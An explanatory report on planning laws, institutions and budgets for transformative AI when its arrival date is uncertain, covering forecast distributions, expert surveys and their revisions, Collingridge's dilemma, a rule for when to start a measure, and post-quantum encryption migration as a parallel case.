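# Planning policy and resources for transformative AI when its arrival date is uncertain

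## What has to be decided before transformative AI arrives

Transformative AI is AI that could change society on a very large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. No system has done that yet, and forecasts of when one will do so differ by decades. Governments and funders still have to choose laws, institutions, research programmes and budgets without knowing when transformative AI might arrive. These choices would matter a great deal if it arrived, and many of them take years to put in place.

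Unemployment insurance is one system that governments may need to change before AI causes widespread layoffs. Ordinary schemes suit an economy in which most people who lose a job soon find another. A government that expected AI to take over a large share of office work might want higher payments, benefits that stay with workers between employers, and far more retraining places. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, point out that these changes would take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that waits for the layoffs before starting will leave people unprotected while they happen.

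The case for spending the money now is weak, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments from evidence published before December 2025, found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. So a minister who proposes the scheme today is asking for money and parliamentary time to address a harm that may be five or forty years away, or may never take the form the scheme is designed for.

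### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more familiar term, but people use it loosely. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that AGI is "not a super useful term" as a sign of the confusion.

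AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, so either could exist without the other. A company could have an AGI that hardly anyone uses, and a system well short of AGI could still radically change one important field after another. An older definition of transformative AI, from the philanthropic grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, requires a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which some modellers represent as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. That is a much higher threshold than a doubling of scientific progress.

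How transformative AI is defined strongly affects both forecasts of its arrival and policy recommendations. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour. In planning exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

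Lead time is the time from the decision to adopt a measure until it takes effect. For the unemployment scheme, it includes the time needed to draft and pass the law, hire staff and build the payment system.

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability, not a calendar date. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. This means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long, not that the model itself worked for five hours. Newer models have since reached longer time horizons.

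### A median is one point on a timeline

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI capability arrives, although in ordinary speech the word means a single date. The median, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, leaves out most of what a planner needs.

Suppose that two forecasters both give 2042 as their median for the start of mass automation. The numbers are invented.

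| Chance that mass automation has begun | by 2033 | by 2037 | by 2042 | by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 3% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Wide forecast | 25% | 37% | 50% | 65% |

If F(t) is the probability that mass automation has begun by year t, then a scheme decided on in year d, with a lead time of L years, has probability F(d + L) of coming too late. A scheme the government decides on in 2027 with a six-year lead time is ready in 2033. The narrow and wide forecasts have the same median, but the chance of being late is 3% on the narrow one and 25% on the wide one.

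Delaying the decision until 2031 raises the chance that the scheme comes too late to 20% under the narrow forecast and 37% under the wide one. The increase is larger under the narrow forecast (17 percentage points against 12) because a government that believes the wide forecast has already accepted much of the risk by 2027. The wide forecast also gives a 35% chance that a scheme ready in 2033 still has no mass layoffs to deal with in 2050, against 10% under the narrow one. A wide distribution therefore makes it more likely both that the scheme comes too late and that it goes unused for a long time.

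Transformative AI may also never arrive, so a timeline's cumulative probability need not reach 100% in any year. The table is useful only if somebody can fill it in. When experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them, planners call the situation deep uncertainty. AI is arguably such a case, because Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or stops, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically.

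### Capability, deployment, transformation

The table also treats arrival as a single event, whereas Sarma and colleagues split it into stages. The first, capability, begins when a system with the relevant ability exists, probably inside the company that built it, though outsiders may struggle to verify this. The next, deployment, begins when firms build the ability into widely used products and ways of working. Societal transformation follows when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable at scale.

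A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because the first prediction is about AI's capability and the second is about the transformation it causes. This distinction explains some, but not all, of the disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

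If the gap between the first stage and the last is long, a government can wait until the capability appears before passing its unemployment scheme into law, and still have the payments ready in time. Electricity gives some reason to expect a long gap, because productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. But factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas software spreads over existing networks, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. A six-year lead time would be short enough for a twenty-year gap but not for a two-year one, and nobody has good evidence on which to expect.

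Other measures must be in place before the later stages. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells access to it. Rules on testing such models therefore have to be in force before deployment. Workforce policy can be set after economic effects appear, provided that a system for paying people already exists.

### Who decides, and what they commit

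Four kinds of decision-maker recur in the planning literature. They control different resources, and their decisions take effect at very different speeds.

| Decision-maker | Typical decisions | What it commits | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Laws, budgets, new public bodies, benefit schemes | Public money and political attention | Slow procedure; few openings for major bills |
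| Governments and their agencies | Rules under existing powers, tests of AI systems, contingency plans | Expert staff, computing capacity for testing | Existing legal powers; shortage of technical skill |
| Public research funders | Research programmes, grants, shared research infrastructure | Grant money, access to computing | Budget cycles; years before research matures |
| Philanthropic funders | Grants to researchers and policy organisations | Private money, staff time | No power to compel anyone |

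AI companies make decisions of their own, and they hold much of the information that the other four need.

Money is the easiest of these resources to count, but often not the scarcest. Computing facilities take a long time to buy and build, and a testing agency cannot use them without experts. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, held a forum in the United States Capitol. Panellists said that the federal government lacked the institutional capacity to respond to more autonomous AI, and that its efforts were fragmented and aimed largely at existing systems. Two members of Congress took part, which shows that private organisations can attract a little political attention to the issue.

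California shows how a decision about AI can pass between the legislature, the governor and outside experts. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The same month, he asked three scholars for advice on how to govern the technology. The advice alone took nine months. Their working group published its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, in June 2025, without arguing for or against any particular law. An executive can act faster, but its actions are easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI didn't outlast the change of administration.

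Some of the slowness has a purpose. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) presents a Delphi study, which questions experts in successive rounds, on European AI policy. Most respondents expected AI to develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next decade, and thought this very undesirable. The study attributes some of the delay to the need for democracies to consult all groups in society. Governments could shorten lead time by consulting less, but some groups might then be left out, which would be a problem particularly for a scheme that taxpayers may have to support for decades before it pays anything out.

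Better forecasts would not lead these bodies to the same decisions. Sarma and colleagues argue that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because they have different aims, options and tolerance for risk.

### The dilemma of control and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the classic account of this predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

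*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology's effects are hard to know early because the technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have deployed it, scaled it up and made it part of social and economic life. By then, firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to AI policy and adds the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

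*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) sets out and then questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time fits AI rather badly. Almost a billion people already use general-purpose AI, so today's systems are becoming entrenched while transformative ones do not yet exist. Governments therefore face the late problem with current systems and the early problem with transformative ones. But they are less ignorant than the dilemma implies, since experience with current systems can inform decisions about their successors. In Genus and Stirling's reading, Collingridge similarly held that knowledge of a class of similar decisions can help to avoid big mistakes even where knowledge of the new technology is missing.

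He thought some control was still possible. He recommended keeping options open, which is valuable in itself while knowledge is still growing. He also preferred decisions with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of correcting a decision that turns out to be mistaken. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. A national benefit scheme shares some of these features, including a long lead time, which makes it risky to wait but also expensive to build the wrong scheme.

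The "evidence dilemma" is a more recent statement of Collingridge's dilemma, specific to AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. Speed matters more here than in Collingridge's account, where a technology gradually becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it. If capabilities can leap, the period in which the evidence is good enough and control is still easy may be very short, or may never occur.

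The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the early mistake differently, as "entrenching ineffective interventions" or even ones that may do harm. On this view, a premature law can become as hard to remove as a technology. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues note that initial technical decisions about the internet persist despite the risks that have emerged since. They use this example to argue for building safety in early, but it is also a reason to worry about getting the early choice wrong.

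They respond to the evidence dilemma by counting more things as evidence, including simulations and historical comparison. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. That is true, but the prediction rests on settled physics, and they call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. A forecast of mass unemployment has no comparable scientific basis.

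### Two ways to be wrong

The first error a planner can make is to prepare too late. Mass layoffs might begin while a bill to help the laid-off workers is still in committee, leaving them with the old benefits or none. A dangerous capability might also appear before any public body can test for it. Sarma and colleagues observe that such harms are vivid and easy to trace to a failure to prepare.

The second is to prepare for something that does not come, or does not come for decades. The preparations then tie up money, staff and legislative time that other needs could have used. Regulation may also favour large companies that can afford to comply over small ones that cannot, and discourage research without anyone knowing it was abandoned. These losses are diffuse and gradual, so they are easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues also recognise the danger that someone who points only to the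 catastrophic case can justify almost any amount of precaution.

A government can also make both errors with a single scheme. If it expects job losses to unfold over years, it will sensibly fund retraining. But if AI then quickly automates a broad range of office work, there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for. In that case, the government will have paid in advance for training that doesn't lead to jobs, and will have to start work on income support after the layoffs have begun.

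## How forecasts have moved and what a planner can take from them

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has been asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth round. The estimate came forward by only two years between the first two surveys, then by 17 years in under three years. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, also reports a 10% chance by 2027, which a government would miss if it read only the 2047 figure.

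AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 answers until September 2026, so its newest figures predate every model released in 2025 and 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% of whom replied, and analysed 1,580 answers. AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruited from. It also cannot fully explain why the forecast date for automating every occupation, 2098, is still 56 years later than the date for automating every task.

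Forecasts with similar dates can refer to different levels of capability. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the experts polled saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, which is close to the latest AI Impacts figure. But Müller and Bostrom used the term for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much easier target than beating people at every task, as in the AI Impacts poll. The two polls, about a decade apart, asked different people, but they suggest that experts now expect the harder achievement at about the date they once gave for the easier one.

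Sarma and colleagues mix up these two definitions in the RAND review. Their methods chapter attaches the easier one to the 2023 survey, although their summary gives the right one. Language models did the primary drafting, and the human authors report that some drafts conflated distinct concepts. They checked the text repeatedly but missed this error. They also call 2047 the latest survey median, which was true when they wrote in early 2026 but no longer is.

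### Opposite directions within a year

Forecasters who revise more often than the surveys have not all moved the same way.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2030 (in 2025) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can code autonomously | 2027 (April 2025) | Early 2030s (December 2025), then earlier again (April 2026) |
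| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 5 to 10 years away (December 2025) | 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) |

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Its average forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five years away within five years, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In early 2026, its median forecast was about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues. The site has several questions on AGI and these figures may not come from the same one, so the three-year shift to a later date is only approximate. Its criteria also set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, because a forecasting site needs questions that somebody can settle.

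The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, follows later that year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the group's new, later dates, including 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now "around 2030". He added that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, so its forecast moved by less than the gap between the scenario's dates and the new ones.

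Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said at the time that many people had pushed their estimates back over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays his remarks from The Guardian.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, moved in the other direction. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he put it five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 in October. He grew more confident partly because of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. A ministry that adjusted its budget after each of these announcements would have cut its preparations at the turn of the year and restored them within months.

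The most recent news is more dramatic but harder to use. In the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". "As soon as" describes the early edge of a distribution, not the median, so someone who thinks 2027 is possible but unlikely could agree with it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also needs careful reading. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median expert in 2025 expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. For one set of 2030 scenarios, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid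 progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. The two can differ a lot, because a panellist could be sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it was.

### Why a forecaster cannot expect to move in a known direction

A forecaster who knows that next year's evidence will raise their probability of early arrival already has a reason to raise it today. A coherent forecaster therefore cannot assume that their own forecast will move earlier next year just because it has before, though a planner may be tempted to extend the trend in this way after several revisions towards earlier dates.

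Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2035. Next year a set of test results will come in, and they will move to 50% if the results are strong and to 20% if they are weak. Let q be the chance of strong results. Today's forecast has to equal the average of next year's possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.30 = 0.50q + 0.20(1 − q)

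This gives q = 1/3, so the forecaster must think weak results twice as likely as strong ones. If they thought both equally likely, the average would be 35%, and they should say 35% now. Under the rule, they can still expect the next revision to be downwards, probably, as long as the less likely upward revision would be large enough to balance it.

The rule applies to probabilities, but a median date can drift predictably. Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35% during the next. Suppose the current term ends without such AI and Kokotajlo learns nothing else. Half of the remaining 72% is 36%, so his new median falls where the original distribution reaches 64% (28% plus 36%), just after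 January 2033. His median would have slipped from 2030 to 2033 without any change in how he thinks about AI. This doesn't break the rule, because there was also a 28% chance that the AI would arrive before the current term ended.

A planner can reasonably predict that survey respondents will keep moving their forecasts earlier, perhaps because the published answers are nearly two years old. A planner who expects this should use the earlier date now, without waiting for the next survey to confirm it.

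A long run of revisions in one direction may also show that forecasters react too slowly to evidence, but two or three revisions by changing groups of respondents are not enough to establish this. Sarma and colleagues cite an older suspicion that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The AI Impacts date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so only the 2024 forecast fits this pattern.

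### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should hold a broad timeline, which spreads substantial probability over many years. He thinks the usual argument between "short" and "long" timelines is the wrong one to have.

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that experts whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to have judged the question better, and he sees no good basis for that assumption. These experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

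The second reason is that many of the experts are themselves very uncertain. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were not aligned with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

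A planner can build a broad timeline by averaging the experts' probabilities, which preserves more information than averaging their dates. Suppose one invented expert gives a 70% chance of arrival by 2033 and another gives 10%. A planner who trusts them equally would put the chance at 40%. Averaging their median years would produce a date that both experts might consider unlikely, and would hide the large risk of early arrival. Ord suggests that a mixture of this kind, made from the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, would be a reasonable choice. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

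The argument is weaker if the experts are not equally reliable or if they copy each other. A mixture also hides why they disagree. Sarma and colleagues would rather have planners understand the models of progress behind the forecasts and test a policy against each model than average the dates. That is good advice for designing a policy, but it does not supply the probability of being late, which planners need to decide when to act. Estimating that probability seems hard without an average that uses explicit weights.

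A broad timeline can still guide planning. Ord gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a measure that takes five years to put in place would have about that chance of being late. He also warns that officials might misuse his argument in two ways. A minister may pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the minister may wait until the uncertainty is resolved, which Ord thinks is very unlikely to happen before transformative AI arrives.

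### Directions are more reliable than dates

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people commonly cite in debates about timelines.

| Signal | Robustness | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | High | Physical resources behind AI | Necessary for capability, but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Industry's belief in near-term progress | Markets can be irrational |
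| Timelines getting shorter across methods | High | Direction of opinion | Varying definitions, biased groups of forecasters |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Whether more computing and data still improve models as expected | May fail if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | Individual estimates | No track record, high sensitivity to assumptions |
| Economic forecasts | Low | Effects on output and jobs | No agreement between disciplines |

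"Robustness" here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a particular date. Training computation for leading models has grown very steadily since 2010, by four to six times a year, but nobody knows how much computation transformative AI needs. Investment is harder to interpret than its high rating suggests, because the companies that spend most also make some of the boldest claims about timelines. They may also be spending out of fear that a competitor will develop transformative AI first.

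The high rating for shortening timelines is the most questionable of the six. Sarma and colleagues base it on agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models that project computing power. But they also say that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The people using these three methods also follow the same model releases and read each other's work, so their forecasts are not independent. The five-year shift towards earlier dates still seems too large to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods would be.

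They treat the later dates forecast in late 2025 as a minor correction to that shift, and say that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has "limited operational consequence". That is fair for someone deciding whether to take AGI seriously at all. But if a planner needs a testing laboratory that takes three years to build, the difference could determine whether it is ready in time.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

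Forecasts of AI can affect when it arrives. A forecast of early arrival may attract money and talent that speed up development, or prompt regulation that slows it. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The industry adopted it as a basis for joint planning, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace.

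AI forecasts already reach people who can act on them. Antena 3 notes that US Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* when he discussed an AI arms race with China. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. A planner should allow for the fact that he was speaking partly to influence what planners do, though that doesn't make his estimate dishonest. He also runs a company that benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

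A single date is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster says what governments and companies will do in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as how a timeline would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. A ministry could use these to see whether its policy would alter the date. If it relied on an unconditional date instead, it might count its policy's effect twice or not at all.

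### One threshold or many

Some researchers object that AGI has no arrival date because it is not a single thing. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls their abilities "spiky" in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He thinks AI is already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways but still lacks some common sense.

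Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said it did, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all respondents were given the same definition, roughly a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, but the spread is striking because the respondents were judging the same existing systems by the same definition.

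Sarma and colleagues have a partial answer. If AGI means matching human experts at every task, the definition is clear even when a system's abilities are uneven, because its weakest ability determines whether it qualifies. But progress is then hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Ord accepts that the term is vague and says that such terms are useful from a distance but much less so close up.

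Planners can avoid much of the problem by forecasting the specific event their measure is for, such as a dangerous capability or mass layoffs. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts capability and deployment separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of that point, and a 50% chance within ten.

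### What a revision should change in a plan

A revised forecast matters to a plan if it changes the chance that the harm comes before the measure is ready. The unemployment scheme that a government decides on in 2027 is ready in 2033. If AI that could do most knowledge work arrives in 2032, Alexander's figures give less than a 25% chance that it is doing half of that work by 2033. If it arrives in 2028, the chance is between 25% and 50%. Moving the forecast arrival date from 2032 to 2028 therefore strengthens the case for starting the scheme, but by much less than someone reading headlines about the change might expect. An agency that has to test the model as soon as it exists loses four years of preparation.

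A change in the median alone is a poor guide. The median can move by a decade while the chance that transformative AI arrives before a measure is ready stays almost the same, if the forecast changes only between 2050 and 2060 and the measure would be ready before then. Planners should therefore ask forecasters for the probability of arrival by the date each measure would be ready, and ask again whenever they revise their forecasts.

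Planners should also ask why the forecast was revised. New evidence about capabilities is a reason to recalculate. If the forecaster has only switched to a definition that is easier to meet, the plan should stay as it was. If the date has slipped only because time has passed, planners who started with the full distribution of arrival dates have already allowed for it.

If the chance that a measure will be late has really risen, the government can start the slowest steps earlier, such as drafting a law or hiring specialists, and look for a smaller version that would be ready sooner. If the chance has fallen, expensive measures that make sense only for an early arrival can wait. But research and specialist training programmes take years to produce anything, and Sarma and colleagues warn that starting and stopping them as estimates shift is costly. A single forecaster's change of mind is not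 enough reason to close such a programme.

One disappointing model is weak evidence against a forecast that spreads AGI's possible arrival over decades, but some officials in Washington drew a much stronger conclusion from GPT-5. After OpenAI's model fell short of many people's expectations, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the pessimists' forecasts had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now effectively disproved, as Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*.

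A year that passes without AGI is only weak evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose a planner trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo does, and an invented sceptic who gives 3%. If 2028 ends without AGI, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 73% chance and the sceptic 97%, so the planner's trust in the first should fall from 50% to about 43%. That might justify a small change to the budget, but not abandoning the preparations.

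## When to start, and when to wait for evidence

Suppose a government is considering a laboratory to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the laboratory would take three years to build and staff. If work starts at the beginning of 2027, the laboratory opens at the beginning of 2030, and if work starts a year later, it opens at the beginning of 2031. The delay matters only if the first dangerous model appears during 2030. If the model appears in 2029, the laboratory is too late either way, and if it appears in 2035, the laboratory is ready either way.

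More generally, let L be the lead time in years. Let p be the probability that the model appears in the one year that begins L years from now, B the benefit of having the laboratory ready when it does, and C the cost of starting a year earlier. Starting now is better than starting next year if

p × B > C

C consists of a year's interest on the construction money, an extra year of running costs, and the value of anything the government would have learned about how to build the laboratory if it had waited. It does not include the full price of the laboratory, which the government pays whichever year it starts.

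Suppose being ready is worth €2 billion and starting a year earlier costs €50 million. The government should then start in 2027 only if the chance of a dangerous model appearing in 2030 is above 2.5%. The four forecasts below are invented.

| Median arrival | Chance of arrival in 2030 | Expected gain from starting in 2027 rather than 2028 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1% | €20 million | Wait a year |
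| 2040 | 5% | €100 million | Start now |
| 2060 | 5% | €100 million | Start now |
| 2028 | 1% | €20 million | Look for something faster |

Two of the forecasts lead to opposite decisions despite having the same median, and two with medians 20 years apart lead to the same decision. Perhaps most surprisingly, the last row shows that someone who is almost sure the model will appear before 2030 has little reason to start a three-year project, and should spend the money on something that will be ready in months.

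The rule is more reliable as a reason to wait than as a reason to start. If p × B is smaller than C, waiting a year is better than starting now. If it is larger, the government should still compare starting now with waiting much longer and with never building the laboratory. Suppose the chance is 3% in 2030 and close to zero in the following nine years. Starting in 2027 rather than 2028 costs €50 million and brings an expected gain of €60 million, but waiting until 2037 would save €500 million and give up only the same €60 million.

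Whether a project is worth doing depends on the total probability that transformative AI will arrive after the project's lead time. Ord, writing for Forethought, gives the example of a book about AI, which he thinks takes about five years from the first plans to having a real effect. He estimates a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he knew it would be in time. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

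The rule also assumes that a late measure is worthless, but an unemployment scheme that opens a year after layoffs begin still helps people. Opening it a year earlier adds a year of payments if layoffs have already begun, so the value of starting earlier depends on the cumulative probability that they have. In the two invented forecasts with a 2042 median, the chance that mass automation has begun by 2033 was 3% for the narrow one and 25% for the wide one. If a year of payments during mass layoffs is worth €40 billion, having the scheme ready in 2033 rather than 2034 is worth about €1.2 billion under the narrow forecast and €10 billion under the wide one. If the earlier start costs €5 billion, it is justified only under the wide forecast.

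### Quantum-safe encryption

Governments already face a similar decision about encryption. Much secure communication depends on public-key cryptography, which ordinary computers cannot break in a practical amount of time but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. No such machine is known to exist, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* (June 2026), and nobody knows exactly when one will. It takes years to replace the vulnerable encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which should resist both kinds of computer.

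Michele Mosca, a cryptography researcher, proposed a test in 2013 for whether an organisation has enough time. A presentation from CryptoExperts (2016) sets it out with three quantities: x is the number of years for which information must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. The organisation should worry if

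x + y > z

The formula includes the replacement time for the same reason that the starting rule includes lead time. It includes the secrecy period because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once the machine exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

Suppose a ministry needs eight years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for ten, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. The ministry finishes seven years before the computer exists, but the messages it sends between the fifth and eighth years still use the old encryption and must stay secret beyond the fifteenth. An adversary who has stored those messages can read them too soon. This is why Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, says that systems meant to provide long-term confidentiality should move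 even sooner than others.

According to Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, Mosca also estimated in April 2015 that a quantum computer had a one in seven chance of breaking some fundamental public-key cryptography by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. An organisation that needed ten years from 2015 to replace its encryption, and six years of secrecy for its messages, would have finished in 2025. By his estimates, the chance of the machine arriving before then was less than one in seven. But messages sent just before the switch had to stay secret until 2031, and the chance of the machine arriving by that date was one in two.

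No organisation could have followed that timetable with standard products, because the replacement did not exist yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its search for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), says that going from a standard to full integration into information systems has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Companies have to build the new methods into products, and organisations then have to buy the products and fit them into their networks.

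The American deadlines have changed as the standards and the forecasts have changed.

| Date | Decision or proposal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Presidential memorandum | Remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
| November 2024 | NIST draft | Discourage common vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 |
| June 2026 | Executive order, for the most important civilian systems | New methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031 |
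| June 2026 | Budget office memorandum | Full migration in 2035 |

Encryption Consulting explains that under the NIST draft, agencies may still use a "deprecated" method with restrictions, but a "disallowed" method is no longer approved. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* describes the 2026 order as bringing deadlines forward by four to five years. That is true of the most important systems, but the deadline for the full migration is still 2035. The extra year for signatures makes sense under Mosca's test, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, but cannot forge signatures before then.

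FedScoop describes the new timeline as a recalibration now that the standards are available. Forecasts for a quantum computer that could break encryption had also moved earlier. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration* reports that the estimated number of physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break a common form of encryption fell from 20 million in 2021 to under 500,000 in March 2026. Techzine reports that Microsoft expects to be able to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, in half the time it originally projected. Microsoft sells quantum technology, so its date deserves the same caution as an AI company's forecast of AGI.

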